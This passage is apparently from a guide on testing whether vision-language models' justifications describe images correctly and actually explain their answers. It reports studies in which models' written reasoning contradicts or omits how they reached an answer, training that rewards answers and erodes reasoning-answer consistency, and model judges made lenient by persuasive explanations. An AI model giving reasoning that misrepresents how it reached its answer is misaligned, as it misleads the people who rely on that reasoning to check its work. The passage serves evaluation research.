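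The physicians may also have missed some flaws. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.917. Jin and colleagues suggest that a grader's ability to spot flaws may depend on being able to answer the question. But each specialty had only one physician, so differences between the specialties could also explain the pattern.

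Later models score higher on the same quiz. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues tested three models on 272 cases published up to March 2025. Claude 3.7 got 89.0% right and GPT-4o 88.6%. The study asked the models to give reasons for their answers, but it reported accuracy and agreement with physicians, not the quality of the reasons. Adding the clinical text to the image raised the three models' accuracy by 28 to 42 percentage points, so much of their accuracy came from the text. We therefore can't tell from the higher scores whether the share of flawed image descriptions has fallen since GPT-4V.

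Expert grades can reveal problems that accuracy scores don't show. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* describes earlier work in which GPT-4 Turbo took Japan's radiology board examination with the images and did no better than a text-only version. Radiologists rated its answers significantly worse when it had the images, because it interpreted them poorly.

### Checking a chain sentence by sentence

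Grading a whole section gives little idea of how much of it is wrong. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) used a model judge to check each sentence of a chain-of-thought. They call a sentence "visually faithful" if it describes the image correctly, which is what accuracy means here.

The tester first collects the model's chain and answer, and splits the chain into sentences. The judge receives the image, the question and the chain, and begins by briefly describing the image itself. It then labels each sentence as perception, if it describes or interprets something in the image, or as reasoning, if it draws a conclusion that goes beyond the image. Finally, it checks each perception sentence against the image. Reasoning sentences get no accuracy label. The result is the unfaithful perception rate:

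unfaithful perception rate = inaccurate perception sentences/all perception sentences

Here is how this would work for a model that mistakes the yellow buoy behind the dog's head for a ball:

| Sentence in the chain | Type | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| A brown dog is standing on a wooden jetty. | Perception | Yes |
| Its mouth is empty. | Perception | No |
| A yellow tennis ball is floating in the water behind it. | Perception | No |
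| The dog has probably just dropped the ball, so the answer is C. | Reasoning | Not applicable |

Two of the three perception sentences are inaccurate, so the rate is 67%, and the method has exposed a coincidentally correct answer.

The rate works less well for other chains. Suppose a model writes that the dog is brown, that the jetty is wooden, and that dogs like to carry balls, so the answer must be C. Both perception sentences are true, so the rate is 0%, but this is a false pass because the model wrote nothing about the dog's mouth. If another model correctly writes that the dog has a tennis ball in its mouth but wrongly writes that the jetty is concrete, its rate is 50%, even though it identified the right evidence. The rate is also 50% for a much more serious mistake in one of Uppaal and colleagues' examples, where a model comparing the number of particles in two solutions miscounts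 one of them.

Four small models' results on MMVP, a multiple-choice test of visual perception, show how far the rate can diverge from accuracy:

| Model | Unfaithful perception rate | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | 11.8% | 50.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| MM-Eureka | 6.9% | 30.7% |

The model with the most right answers also had the highest rate of false statements, and the one with the fewest right answers had the lowest. Four models that share the same base are too few to establish a trend. But a low rate doesn't guarantee that a model sees what a question depends on, and a model could lower its rate just by adding safe remarks about the background.

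To check the judges, Uppaal and colleagues took 300 chains from a small model answering questions from MMEVALPRO, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues. Two of them counted the perception sentences and the inaccurate ones in each chain, and four model judges did the same. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if two graders always give the same numbers and near 0 if their numbers are unrelated. Claude 4 Sonnet, the judge they chose, reached 0.93 on the count of perception sentences and 0.69 on the count of inaccurate ones. No judge did better on the second count, and the weakest, LLaVA-NeXT, reached 0.45.

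Even 0.69 may overstate agreement, because it compares only the totals for each chain. If a person marks the second sentence inaccurate and the judge marks the third, each has counted one inaccurate sentence, so they score as agreeing perfectly. Agreement varied by subject, from 0.56 on science questions to 0.73 on mathematical ones. Having the judge describe the image first raised overall agreement from 0.66 to 0.69. When the judge also had to give a reason for every label, agreement fell to 0.65.

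Uppaal and colleagues then tried correcting the reasoning chains. A stronger model flagged the first inaccurate sentence, and the original model rewrote it and continued from there. For ThinkLite-VL on MMVP, the unfaithful perception rate fell from 8.4% to 1.7% and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. OpenVLThinker's rate also fell, from 11.8% to 2.3%, but its accuracy dropped from 50.7% to 47.7%, so correcting false statements about the image did not always improve accuracy. Some of the fall in the rates is unsurprising, since one Claude model chose which sentences to rewrite and another graded the result.

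Of 5,532 sentences that went back for rewriting, 2,217 (40%) still failed after three attempts. Uppaal and colleagues think the model probably lacked the visual knowledge to describe these details correctly. The flagging model may also have flagged some sentences that were correct.

### How well model judges hold up

A judge has to weigh the picture against a text that someone has written to sound right. Cai and colleagues measured how much the text matters by keeping the image, question and answer the same and changing only the explanation. Their questions covered medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. Fourteen model judges saw each answer without the answer key and rated it from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". GPT-5.4 mini had written all the answers and explanations. The figures are averages over the judges:

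| Explanation shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification written afterwards | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain-of-thought written with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary explanations misled the judges about as much as arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques, including threats and appeals to authority. When judges saw an answer without an explanation and called it "definitely incorrect", they accepted the same answer 36–39% of the time after seeing a plausible explanation for it.

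The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so their overall accuracy barely changed, going from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes/no decisions, separates the ability to tell right from wrong answers from the general readiness to accept. Let W be the share of wrong answers rejected and R the share of right answers rejected, and let z convert a share into its position on the normal curve. Then:

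discrimination = z(W) − z(R)

criterion = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)]

A lower criterion means that the judge accepts answers more readily. Calculated from the averages in the table, discrimination rises from 0.54 to 0.61 and the criterion falls from −0.46 to −0.84 when a plain justification is added. Cai and colleagues did the calculation separately for each judge and found the same pattern. The judges became clearly more lenient, with no clear change in how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

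Explanations misled the judges only when the text supported the specific answer. Vague text about "key visual elements" made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation that belonged to a different question made them much stricter. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 57.5% when they saw a plain one, and 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named.

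Some judges became stricter when given an explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with one. GPT-5.6 Luna also became stricter on the main set, but explanations misled it on the photographs. Cai and colleagues ran the proprietary judges at the lowest reasoning setting, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

Knowing the right answer helped judges reject wrong ones, but they still accepted some. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly themselves and rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers, which fell to 77% when those answers came with persuasive explanations. On average, judges rejected more wrong answers when told to be conservative or to answer the question before judging, but the effect varied widely by judge. The instruction to be conservative raised the rejection rate by 22.7 percentage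 points for Gemma 3-12B and lowered it by 1.0 for InternVL3.5-8B.

In a multiple-choice test the tester already has the answer key, so the judge only has to decide whether the justification describes the image correctly. Cai and colleagues did not test that task, but the same problem could well arise, since the judge must still reject plausible text when the image contradicts it. A right answer may make the problem worse, because there is less reason to doubt a false statement that leads to the right letter.

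PRISM-Bench comes closer to the task of finding a mistake in a justification. Its 1,027 puzzles come from material for China's civil service examination. For each puzzle, OpenAI's o3 took a correct chain of reasoning, inserted an error at a randomly chosen step, and rewrote the later steps to follow from it. In one puzzle, black circles divide the white circles in a grid into two regions. The altered chain has three regions instead, which leads to option B rather than A. The model being tested sees the puzzle and the altered chain and must name the first wrong step. Human annotators working independently agreed with the intended step in 92.6% of the cases they checked.

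The best of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.5, found the step containing the error 60.9% of the time, and the worst 17.5%. No model found more than 64.1% of the errors that involved misperceiving the figure. The task was in some ways easier than real grading, because the models were told that every chain contained exactly one error. The test also could not measure how often they would report an error in a correct chain.

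Skill at solving the puzzles only weakly predicted skill at finding errors (rank correlation 0.32). Gemma 3-27B ranked second at finding errors but solved only 21.0% of the puzzles. Even strong models missed the planted error in roughly 40% of the puzzles they could solve. A tester therefore can't choose a judge by its score on the original test.

Qian and colleagues also found that the models were better at checking individual claims than whole arguments. On average, the models located the error in 57.0% of chains that jumped to a conclusion too early, 37.6% of chains in which only the final deduction was wrong, and 28.7% of chains with steps in the wrong order. Gemma's success rate fell from 68.4% for errors at the second step to 32.8% for errors at the sixth.

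These results support giving a judge one statement at a time, without the chosen option or the rest of the argument. Wang and Zang scored each step separately so that the other steps would not influence its score. Each statement has to make sense alone, so "it is yellow" would become "the object in the dog's mouth is yellow". The tester can then mix in statements known to be true or false and count how often the judge gets them wrong.

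### Writing the rubric

A rubric is a list of what the grader should look for and how to mark it. Labels such as "partially correct" are hard to use because they combine different kinds of flaw. A false statement tells us that the model described something wrongly. An omission tells us only that the model did not write it down. Either can be decisive or harmless, depending on whether the right answer depends on it:

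| | Decisive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The dog's mouth is empty. | The jetty is concrete. |
| Omission | The model never says what is in the dog's mouth. | The model does not mention the dog's colour. |

Only a decisive false statement is good evidence that the answer wasn't grounded in the image, and even then the grader should check whether the model corrected itself later. Harmless false statements are worth counting separately, since a model that makes many of them may be inventing much of its description.

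Omissions can matter as much as false statements. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) describes a model given an abdominal CT scan. The model reported bright areas around the aorta, the body's main artery, but did not mention calcification, which was the actual finding. It then identified the bright areas as fat and gave the wrong answer. With multiple-choice options, a model could make the same omission and still pick the right answer by luck, and a grader who looked only for false statements might miss where the reasoning went wrong.

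The rubric in *MM-THEBench* (2026) makes part of this distinction. For each rubric item, the judge decides whether the model's reasoning satisfies it and, if not, whether the cause was a hallucination (something the model made up). Uppaal and colleagues dealt with the other part when they corrected reasoning chains. They prompted the judge to count every inaccurate description when measuring the unfaithful perception rate, but to ignore errors irrelevant to the question when choosing which sentences to rewrite.

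The tester should list the decisive facts before reading any justifications, or the list may be shaped by what the models wrote. For the dog question, it is enough for the model to say that the dog has a yellow tennis ball in its mouth. "A fuzzy yellow ball" should count too, because it rules out the other three options. A chart or a medical scan may need several facts, and experts may disagree about which ones are decisive. In medicine, it helps to grade the description separately from the diagnosis. The rubric in *Med-CMR* (2025) does this by having the grader compare the model's description with a caption of the image and ignore whether the medical conclusion is right.

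Once the facts are written down, the judge may not need the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gives the judge the question, a reference answer, the rubric and the model's answer, but by default not the image, so the judge cannot substitute its own reading of the image for the reference. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) also withholds the images, and three leading models used as judges agreed with one another on more than 90% of rubric items. This suggests that the grading is consistent, but the three could still make the same mistakes.

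Comparisons with people are more informative. In *Sci-MMR* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as the judge, matched the human consensus on 92% of final answers, 87% of intermediate claims and 85% of items of evidence. Agreement was much lower in the *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), where the judge did receive the original images. That judge agreed with the human grader on 70.8% of judgements overall and 66.5% of those about images. After correction for chance, overall agreement was 0.41. The tasks differ too much for us to attribute the gap to showing the judge the images, but a detailed rubric does not guarantee that a model judge will be reliable.

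A judge without the image can check whether the model mentioned the tennis ball, but not whether the dog is really standing next to the red bucket that the model also described. It therefore makes sense to grade twice, first checking the decisive facts against the rubric without the image, then checking each remaining statement against the image.

Human graders need practice as well. For *Multi-Crit* (2025), nine doctoral students first worked through 20 shared examples with written criteria. Three students then compared each pair of model responses, and average kappas were 0.718 on open-ended tasks and 0.805 on reasoning tasks, well above the 0.470 for GPT-4V's image descriptions. Choosing between two responses is probably easier than deciding whether a medical description is complete, so the training may explain only part of the difference.

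Some justifications cannot be graded as a pass or a fail. If the model writes only "C, because dogs like tennis balls", it may have seen the ball without saying so, or it may have relied on what dogs usually carry. Marking this as a failure of perception could be wrong, so the tester can record the justification as undecided and ask the model directly what is in the dog's mouth.

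## Why a good justification may not be the reason for the answer

Suppose the model chooses C and writes that the dog has a yellow tennis ball in its mouth. This justification is accurate, but it is faithful only if seeing the ball led the model to choose C. The model may instead have chosen C because it was the only option that mentioned a colour, and identified the ball only when generating the justification.

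A justification and an answer can be connected in two simple ways. In the diagrams below, the internal state is the numbers the model computes from the image and the question, and each arrow points from a cause to its effect.

Through the text: image and question → internal state → justification → answer

Side by side: justification ← internal state → answer

A model may write its reasoning and then answer from what it wrote, or it may produce the answer and the justification separately, in which case a different justification would have left the answer unchanged. Reasons written after the answer letter cannot have caused it. When the reasoning comes first, the answer may depend on both the reasoning and the image, because the model still has the image while it writes.

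In the side-by-side arrangement, an accurate justification can accompany a coincidentally correct answer, as when the model picks C from the wording of the options and then describes the ball. A poor justification can also accompany an answer that came from seeing the image. The model might detect the ball, choose C because of it, and then write that the ball is floating in the water. A justification can also be faithful to the model's reason but inaccurate about the image, as when the model mistakes the buoy for a ball, chooses C for that reason and says so.

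The connection between the written reasoning and the answer may also change while the model is writing. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) found that vision-language models can make simple visual judgements without written reasoning but have more trouble combining them. When the models reasoned through questions that required combining judgements, a probe could read the answer from their internal states, often before they finished writing. The earlier text may have helped produce the answer, while the later text added little. Nobody can tell from the text alone where this change happens, so researchers alter the text or the image and check whether the answer changes.

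### Planting false text

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five open models on questions about counting and spatial relations. All five were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong option at random and generated a short text supporting it. In some runs they put this text before the question as a caption, and in others they put it at the start of the model's own reasoning, which the model then had to continue. On the dog question, the reasoning might begin "The dog has a shoe in its mouth."

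Both kinds of text lowered accuracy substantially, but some models still gave many right answers. A language model then judged whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer. After a misleading opening, the two often disagreed, even when the answer was right. In one published example, the model picks the correct option while its reasoning asserts the opposite. The models that best withstood the planted text were also the most inconsistent, even on unaltered questions. The judge seems reliable on this narrow task, since it and two other judges all agreed on 89–94% of cases.

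The models differed in how much the text affected their answers. For SpaceR, the probability of the correct letter in an ordinary run predicted very well which answers would survive the planted text, with an AUROC above 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction). SpaceR's answers seem to have come largely from whatever produced them in the ordinary run, alongside the reasoning. That source could equally be perception or a clue in the options. In Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, a misleading opening pushed the probability of the correct letter close to zero. Adding "but I think" after the false text restored much of it, so the models still had the information they needed.

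Consistency is weaker than faithfulness. If the reasoning ends in C and the model answers C, the two are consistent even if the model would have chosen C whatever it had written. So the judge could catch some unfaithful justifications but could not confirm that the others were faithful.

The closed models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, lost less accuracy than the open models, and their reasoning matched their answers much more often. The comparison is not exact, because outsiders cannot write the opening of a closed model's reasoning, so Zhao and colleagues used the prompt to insist that the model begin with the false text. The closed models also made mistakes, such as calling a cooler a "bucket", which fit a misleading caption. A grader who saw only the justification would think the model had misread the image, although the caption probably caused the mistake.

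Training may be part of the reason that a model's reasoning doesn't always match its answer. When Zhao and colleagues trained their own models, they gave most of the reward for a right answer and none for reasoning that agreed with it. Accuracy rose during training while the reasoning became less consistent with the answers, although the results varied a lot between repeated runs. Adding a reward for this consistency could restore it. But when the researchers combined this reward with training on planted text, both true and false, training could become unstable, and the models gained little resistance to misleading text.

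*Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) measured how often vision-language models can recover from a false statement in their reasoning. The researchers assembled 3,000 questions about natural scenes, charts and maths problems shown as images, and tested ten open-weight models. They planted one sentence at the start of each model's reasoning and let the model continue. The sentence was true, false or neutral, and the neutral one said only that the model would examine the image carefully. To exclude questions that a model couldn't otherwise answer, they counted only those it answered correctly both with the true sentence and with no planted sentence.

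| Questions | Right after a neutral sentence | Right after a false sentence | Gave the answer that the false sentence implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 94.3% | 49.8% | 46.0% |
| Charts | 96.0% | 69.1% | 19.8% |
| Maths problems | 93.6% | 77.6% | 14.3% |

In one example, Kimi-VL-A3B correctly identified a cap as black, but answered "red" when a false statement that the cap was red was inserted at the start of its reasoning. Models varied widely in how often they still gave the right answer after a false statement. On natural scenes, Gemma-4-26B did so 84.0% of the time and ERNIE-4.5-VL 16.2%. Even when models had given the right answer a probability of at least 99% without the false statement, they still gave it only 47.5% of the time on average once the statement was inserted.

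Models corrected a false sentence much more often from text than from an image. When a written description replaced the natural scene, average recovery rose from 50% to 86%. Some of this gain may come from how plainly the descriptions stated the answer. The researchers checked 500 descriptions and found that they had added a clause stating the decisive fact to 110 of them. The gap between text and image was 48.7 percentage points for those 110 and still 30.5 points for the rest.

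Most models were less likely to correct the mistake when the false sentence began with "Looking at the image". On a subset of the natural scenes, this phrase reduced Qwen3-VL-30B's recovery from 63.6% to 40.6%. A grader may nonetheless trust a statement more because the model has written that it looked.

What the models wrote when they recovered bears most directly on grading. Claude and Gemini each labelled a sample of 3,000 responses, of which 1,996 ended in the right answer:

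| What the model did before a right answer | Claude's labels | Gemini's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Used the true fact without mentioning the false sentence | 60.7% | 54.7% |
| Stated that the false sentence contradicted the image | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Built on the false sentence in its reasoning | 14.3% | 14.1% |

More than half of the recoveries were therefore silent. In these cases, the text left out something important about how the model reached its answer. The models may still have checked the image, as Lyu and colleagues point out, because information can affect an answer without appearing in the text. In about one in seven recoveries, the reasoning relied on the false sentence but the answer was still right.

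Lyu and colleagues also searched all 24,451 responses for cases in which the reasoning explicitly reached an answer. It reached the false answer in 2,914 cases, but in 742 of those (25%) the final answer was still right. The opposite change, from the right answer in the reasoning to the false one at the end, happened only 22 times. MiMo-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B produced 469 of the 742. The models typically started the question again after their reasoning block had ended, then answered from the image. A tester who graded only the reasoning block would wrongly fail these responses.

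The researchers planted these false sentences, so the figures do not measure how often models write unfaithful justifications in ordinary use. When a model produces a false sentence itself, it may well have misperceived the image, and looking again would then be less likely to help.

### Swapping the image after the model has reasoned

The opposite experiment keeps the text and changes the image. For *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took questions from benchmarks of mathematical and university-level problems and created 800 pairs of images that looked very similar but had different right answers. After the model had reasoned about one image, they replaced it with the other, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's own text, and let the model continue. For the dog question, the new photograph would show a shoe in the dog's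 mouth, while the model's earlier reasoning would still describe a tennis ball. A model that used the new photograph properly would change its answer to B.

All fifteen models scored 17.9 to 60.3 points worse after the swap than when they saw the replacement image from the start. The researchers also tried a version in which the user asked the model, in a new message, to look again. The table gives the results for the two model sizes they tested this way. "Thinking" versions are trained in long reasoning, while "Instruct" versions are the ordinary ones.

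| Model | Replacement image from the start | After the swap | After the swap and a user's request to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The thinking versions lost more accuracy, and the loss grew as the researchers left more of the earlier reasoning in place. The user's request nearly restored the largest model's accuracy, so the model could still read the replacement image even with all of its old reasoning present.

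The swap shows that once a model has written its reasoning, its answer depends mostly on that text, so in this case the justification may well be the main reason for the answer. That makes it more useful to a tester. The experiment doesn't show that these models ignore images. They could answer questions about the original images too, and their reasoning presumably drew on what was in those images.

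The remark about checking again, however, describes a second look that had little effect on the answer. The models often write such remarks unprompted, and swapping the image at one of those points gave equally poor or worse results in most cases. A grader should therefore give no credit for a model's statement that it has checked the image.

Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its input when it produces the next word. A user's request raised attention to the image about twice as much as the model's own remark did. After a swap, doubling the attention weights on the image raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%. But when Lyu and colleagues doubled the weights in tests of two other models with planted false sentences, recovery changed by only −2.7 and +0.5 points. Models that accepted a false sentence usually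 gave the image about as much attention as models that rejected it. A lack of attention is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and treating a high attention score as proof that an answer came from the image would be risky.

Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, ran a similar experiment with simpler questions, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. Each image had a twin in which the other shape was in front. Zhang took the model's own reasoning about the original, removed the concluding sentence, and had the model answer from the remaining text with either the original or the twin:

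image effect = share choosing the original's correct answer with the original − share choosing that same answer with the twin

The effect is 100 points if the answer always follows the image and 0 if the image makes no difference. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 62.3 points when the model answered directly and 8.4 when it answered from its fixed reasoning. For Molmo-7B-D, it fell from 76.5 to 8.9. With photographs and their mirror images, the average for seven models fell from 69.6 to 3.4.

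Some of the strongest closed models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon, instead followed the new image when it contradicted what they had correctly written about the old one. Claude and GPT reasoned again before answering, which may have let them correct the text. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 stuck to their text, but Zhang had turned their reasoning off, so they might have done better with it on. If a model consults the image again just before it answers, its written justification may influence the answer less than it does in the small open models.

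### How asking for reasoning changes the score

Asking a model to reason before it answers helps on some kinds of task and hurts on others. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 models on 12 kinds of task. For the models without special training in reasoning, it compared direct answers with answers given after a chain-of-thought. On average, reasoning first lowered performance by 4.6% on visual grounding (finding an object's position in the image) and by 4.8% on counting. It raised performance by 6.1% on mathematical problems and by 4.9% on questions about several images. Performance on reading text from images barely changed (+0.8%). The paper suggests that the extra steps are unnecessary or even distracting when a task mainly requires perception. The models in this comparison, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are now old.

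The evidence on spatial questions is mixed. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Kancheti and Balasubramanian report that reasoning before answering consistently lowered performance in an evaluation of 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks. *Look Light, Think Heavy* found a small average gain of 0.6% on its spatial tasks. The effect evidently depends on the models and the questions, so a tester cannot correct for it by adding a few points to the score.

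Zhang studied how reasoning leads to these errors in open models. Neutral filler text of the same length as the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points when the model answered in a new turn, and showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points. The length of the text was therefore not the main problem. Zhang also examined 3,014 cases in which a model was right when it answered directly but wrong when it reasoned first. In 57% of these cases, the reasoning ended with a false statement about which shape was in front. In another 24%, the statement was true but the model still picked the wrong option, mostly when the question reversed the relation. For example, a model might write that the circle is in front of the square and then deny that the square is behind the circle.

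We can't assume that the model perceived the image correctly and then described it badly in all 3,014 cases. Each question had only two options, so a model that guessed would be right half the time. Several models also relied on a rule of thumb that the lower shape is closer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B followed this rule on 96.2% of the questions in a set designed to make the rule useless, and scored 52.4%. Molmo-7B-D is a better example of reasoning spoiling perception. When answering directly, it scored 88.2% on the same set, which neither guessing nor the rule can explain. It lost 13.1 points when it reasoned first.

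The six closed models that Zhang tested did not lose accuracy in this way, because what they wrote about the shapes was as accurate as their direct answers. Asking the best current models for reasoning may therefore lower their perception scores less than the older results suggest.

### What a false statement still tells the tester

A false statement about the decisive evidence suggests that the model may not have seen it, whether or not the answer was based on that statement. Suppose a dog has a ball in its mouth, but the model writes that the mouth is empty and then chooses C, the correct answer. If the model derived C from what it wrote, it relied on a false premise and was right by coincidence. If the statement and the answer came separately from the same internal state, the statement still makes it less likely that the model detected the ball, because a model that detected it is more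 likely to report it than one that did not. The false statement doesn't rule out that the model saw the ball.

Models also usually answer in line with what they write. In Zhang's experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B's final answer matched the relation in its reasoning 99.6% of the time when that relation was true and 94.8% when it was false. Across the seven small models, the lowest figure was 75.5%. A right answer after a decisive false statement is therefore unusual enough to be worth investigating.

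An accurate statement is weaker evidence, because the model may have detected the ball only when asked for a reason, or inferred it from the text.

To see how much asking for reasoning changes the answers, the tester can run the model once with only a letter as its answer and once with reasoning before the answer. Some open models reason by default, so Zhao and colleagues stopped them by filling the reasoning block with only a remark that this should be the final answer. In 23 of 25 comparisons, accuracy changed by less than 2.3 points. In the other two, leaving out the reasoning raised accuracy by 5.2 and 6.2 points, even though the questions needed several steps and reasoning might have been expected to help.

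A small change in the total can hide many changes in individual answers. In an invented example, a model gets 70 of 100 questions right in both runs, but only 60 of them are the same questions:

| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right with a letter only | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong with a letter only | 10 | 20 |

The score is the same, but 20 questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, so the tester should also repeat the letter-only run. If two letter-only runs already differ on 16 questions, asking for reasoning probably had little effect.

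The comparison also helps in interpreting each justification. The model got 60 questions right both with and without written reasoning, so it did not need the reasoning to reach those answers, although the text may still be good evidence of what it can see. For the 10 it got right only with reasoning, the text probably contributed to the answer, so a false statement in it is more serious. For the 10 it got right only without reasoning, the justification belongs to a different answer, so using it to mark down the original could produce a false fail.

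A tester who can edit the model's reasoning can run a more direct check. On the dog question, the tester changes "tennis ball" to "shoe" in the model's text and lets the model finish. If the model switches to B, the text affects the answer. Zhang did the reverse with six open models, correcting the first statement about the shapes when it was wrong. Five of them then scored 14.3 to 34.9 points higher than when they answered directly, so the text strongly influenced their answers. The sixth, Molmo-7B-D, scored 12.3 points lower even with a true statement in its reasoning.

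## Follow-up questions about what is in the image

The tester can also set aside the model's reasons and ask about the fact that the answer depends on. For the dog on the jetty, the tester could show the photograph without the four options and ask, "What is in the dog's mouth?" This is a classification follow-up, in which the model has to name something in the image, give one of its properties, or say whether it is there.

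Follow-ups are most useful when the original question requires both looking at the image and making an inference. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 with the question "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" Answering it properly requires seeing the banana's colour and knowing that yellow bananas are usually ripe. The follow-up, "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?", asks only about the colour. In their example, the model correctly answered that some yellow bananas were ripe, then answered that they were green.

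To find out how common this was, Selvaraju and colleagues built the VQA-introspect dataset. Crowd workers picked questions from the VQA dataset that need knowledge or logic as well as perception. For each of about 77,000 such questions, three workers wrote simpler sub-questions about what the image shows, for a total of about 238,000.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Pythia, one of the best systems of 2018. Each main question was paired with each of its sub-questions, and the pairs fell into four groups:

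| | Sub-question right | Sub-question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main question right | 50.05% | 19.73% |
| Main question wrong | 17.40% | 12.83% |

When Pythia got the main question right, it got the sub-question wrong in 28.14% of cases (the table gives 28.27%). In 9.02% of cases, it got the main question right but all of its sub-questions wrong.

As a baseline, Pythia failed 12.83/(17.40 + 12.83), or 42%, of the perception sub-questions whose main question it got wrong. Its failure rate was only 14 percentage points lower when it got the main question right. Part of that gap could come from a habit of answering "yes", which would make a model right on both questions whenever "yes" was the answer to both.

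Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a model can get a sub-question wrong even when it used the image to answer the main question. The model might have judged the banana ripe from its black spots. It might have used the colour correctly but failed to connect it with the word "yellow", or misunderstood the sub-question. They still think a shortcut or a lucky guess is more likely.

The opposite pattern, a wrong answer followed by a right sub-answer, suggests that the model went wrong after perceiving the evidence. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) calls this a process failure.

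### Choosing the fact to ask about

A good follow-up asks about a fact that is necessary for the answer and sufficient to determine it, and is no harder than the original question. Here is how some candidates for the dog question compare:

| Follow-up | Necessary? | Sufficient? | No harder than the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there anything in the dog's mouth? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What colour is the object in the dog's mouth? | No, its shape is enough | Probably, since the other objects are rarely yellow | Yes |
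| What is in the dog's mouth? | Yes | Yes | About the same |
| What brand name is on the ball? | No | The wording gives the answer away | No |

A tester can check whether a fact is necessary to the answer by imagining that only that fact is different. If the dog were holding a red tennis ball in its mouth, C would still be the best of the four options, so a model could get the colour wrong and still have a grounded answer. If the dog were holding a shoe, the right option would be B.

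Selvaraju and colleagues did not test whether the sub-questions were necessary for answering the main question. They thought this would be too hard because workers would have had to think of every possible way to answer the main question. Fixed options make the task easier, but many questions can still be answered from any of several independent pieces of evidence. In one VQA-introspect example, the main question is whether a street scene appears to be an emergency, and the sub-questions ask about ambulances, a fire engine and people standing in the road. A model could miss the fire engine and still answer the main question correctly from the ambulances.

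They tested sufficiency by showing workers the sub-questions and their correct answers, but not the image, and asking them the main question. At least two out of three workers got it right for 89.3% of the questions, compared with 52% when workers had neither the image nor the sub-answers. The sub-answers therefore contained most of the visual information that people needed. But the workers saw all the sub-answers for a question together, so the result does not show that any single one was sufficient.

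A model can do the same check much more cheaply. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) replaced pictures of altered animals and objects with a sentence giving the true count, such as the number of legs on a pig. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B both answered every question correctly from the sentence, so the count was sufficient. With neither image nor sentence, they got less than 1% right, so they could hardly ever guess the count.

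The easiest way to check difficulty is to give both questions to people, although a question that is easy for people can be hard for a model. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) generated simple visual tasks such as counting shapes and matching figures. People got 96.49% right and the best model about 50%. Accuracy also dropped when objects shrank to about the size of the squares, typically 14 pixels wide, that an image encoder divides the picture into. A model could therefore see the tennis ball and still get a follow-up question about its seam wrong.

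Requiring a model to answer several follow-ups correctly makes false fails more common. Suppose a model perceives everything it needs but gets 10% of follow-ups wrong for unrelated reasons, such as odd wording. With three independent follow-ups, it would get at least one wrong 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). If one right answer out of three were enough to pass, a model that guesses on yes/no questions would pass 87.5% of the time.

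Models can write follow-ups too, but someone should check them. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model to ask itself sub-questions before answering. For "What sport is being played?", it sometimes asked "What game is this?", which only rewords the original. A rewording can show whether the model answers consistently, but a model that got the original right from a cue in the text may well get the reworded version right the same way.

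### Yes/no questions, options and lists

The format affects how easily a model can pass without seeing the evidence.

| Format | Example | Chance of passing by random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no question | Is there a ball in the dog's mouth? | 50% |
| A pair of yes/no questions | Is there a ball in the dog's mouth? Is there a stick in the dog's mouth? | 25% |
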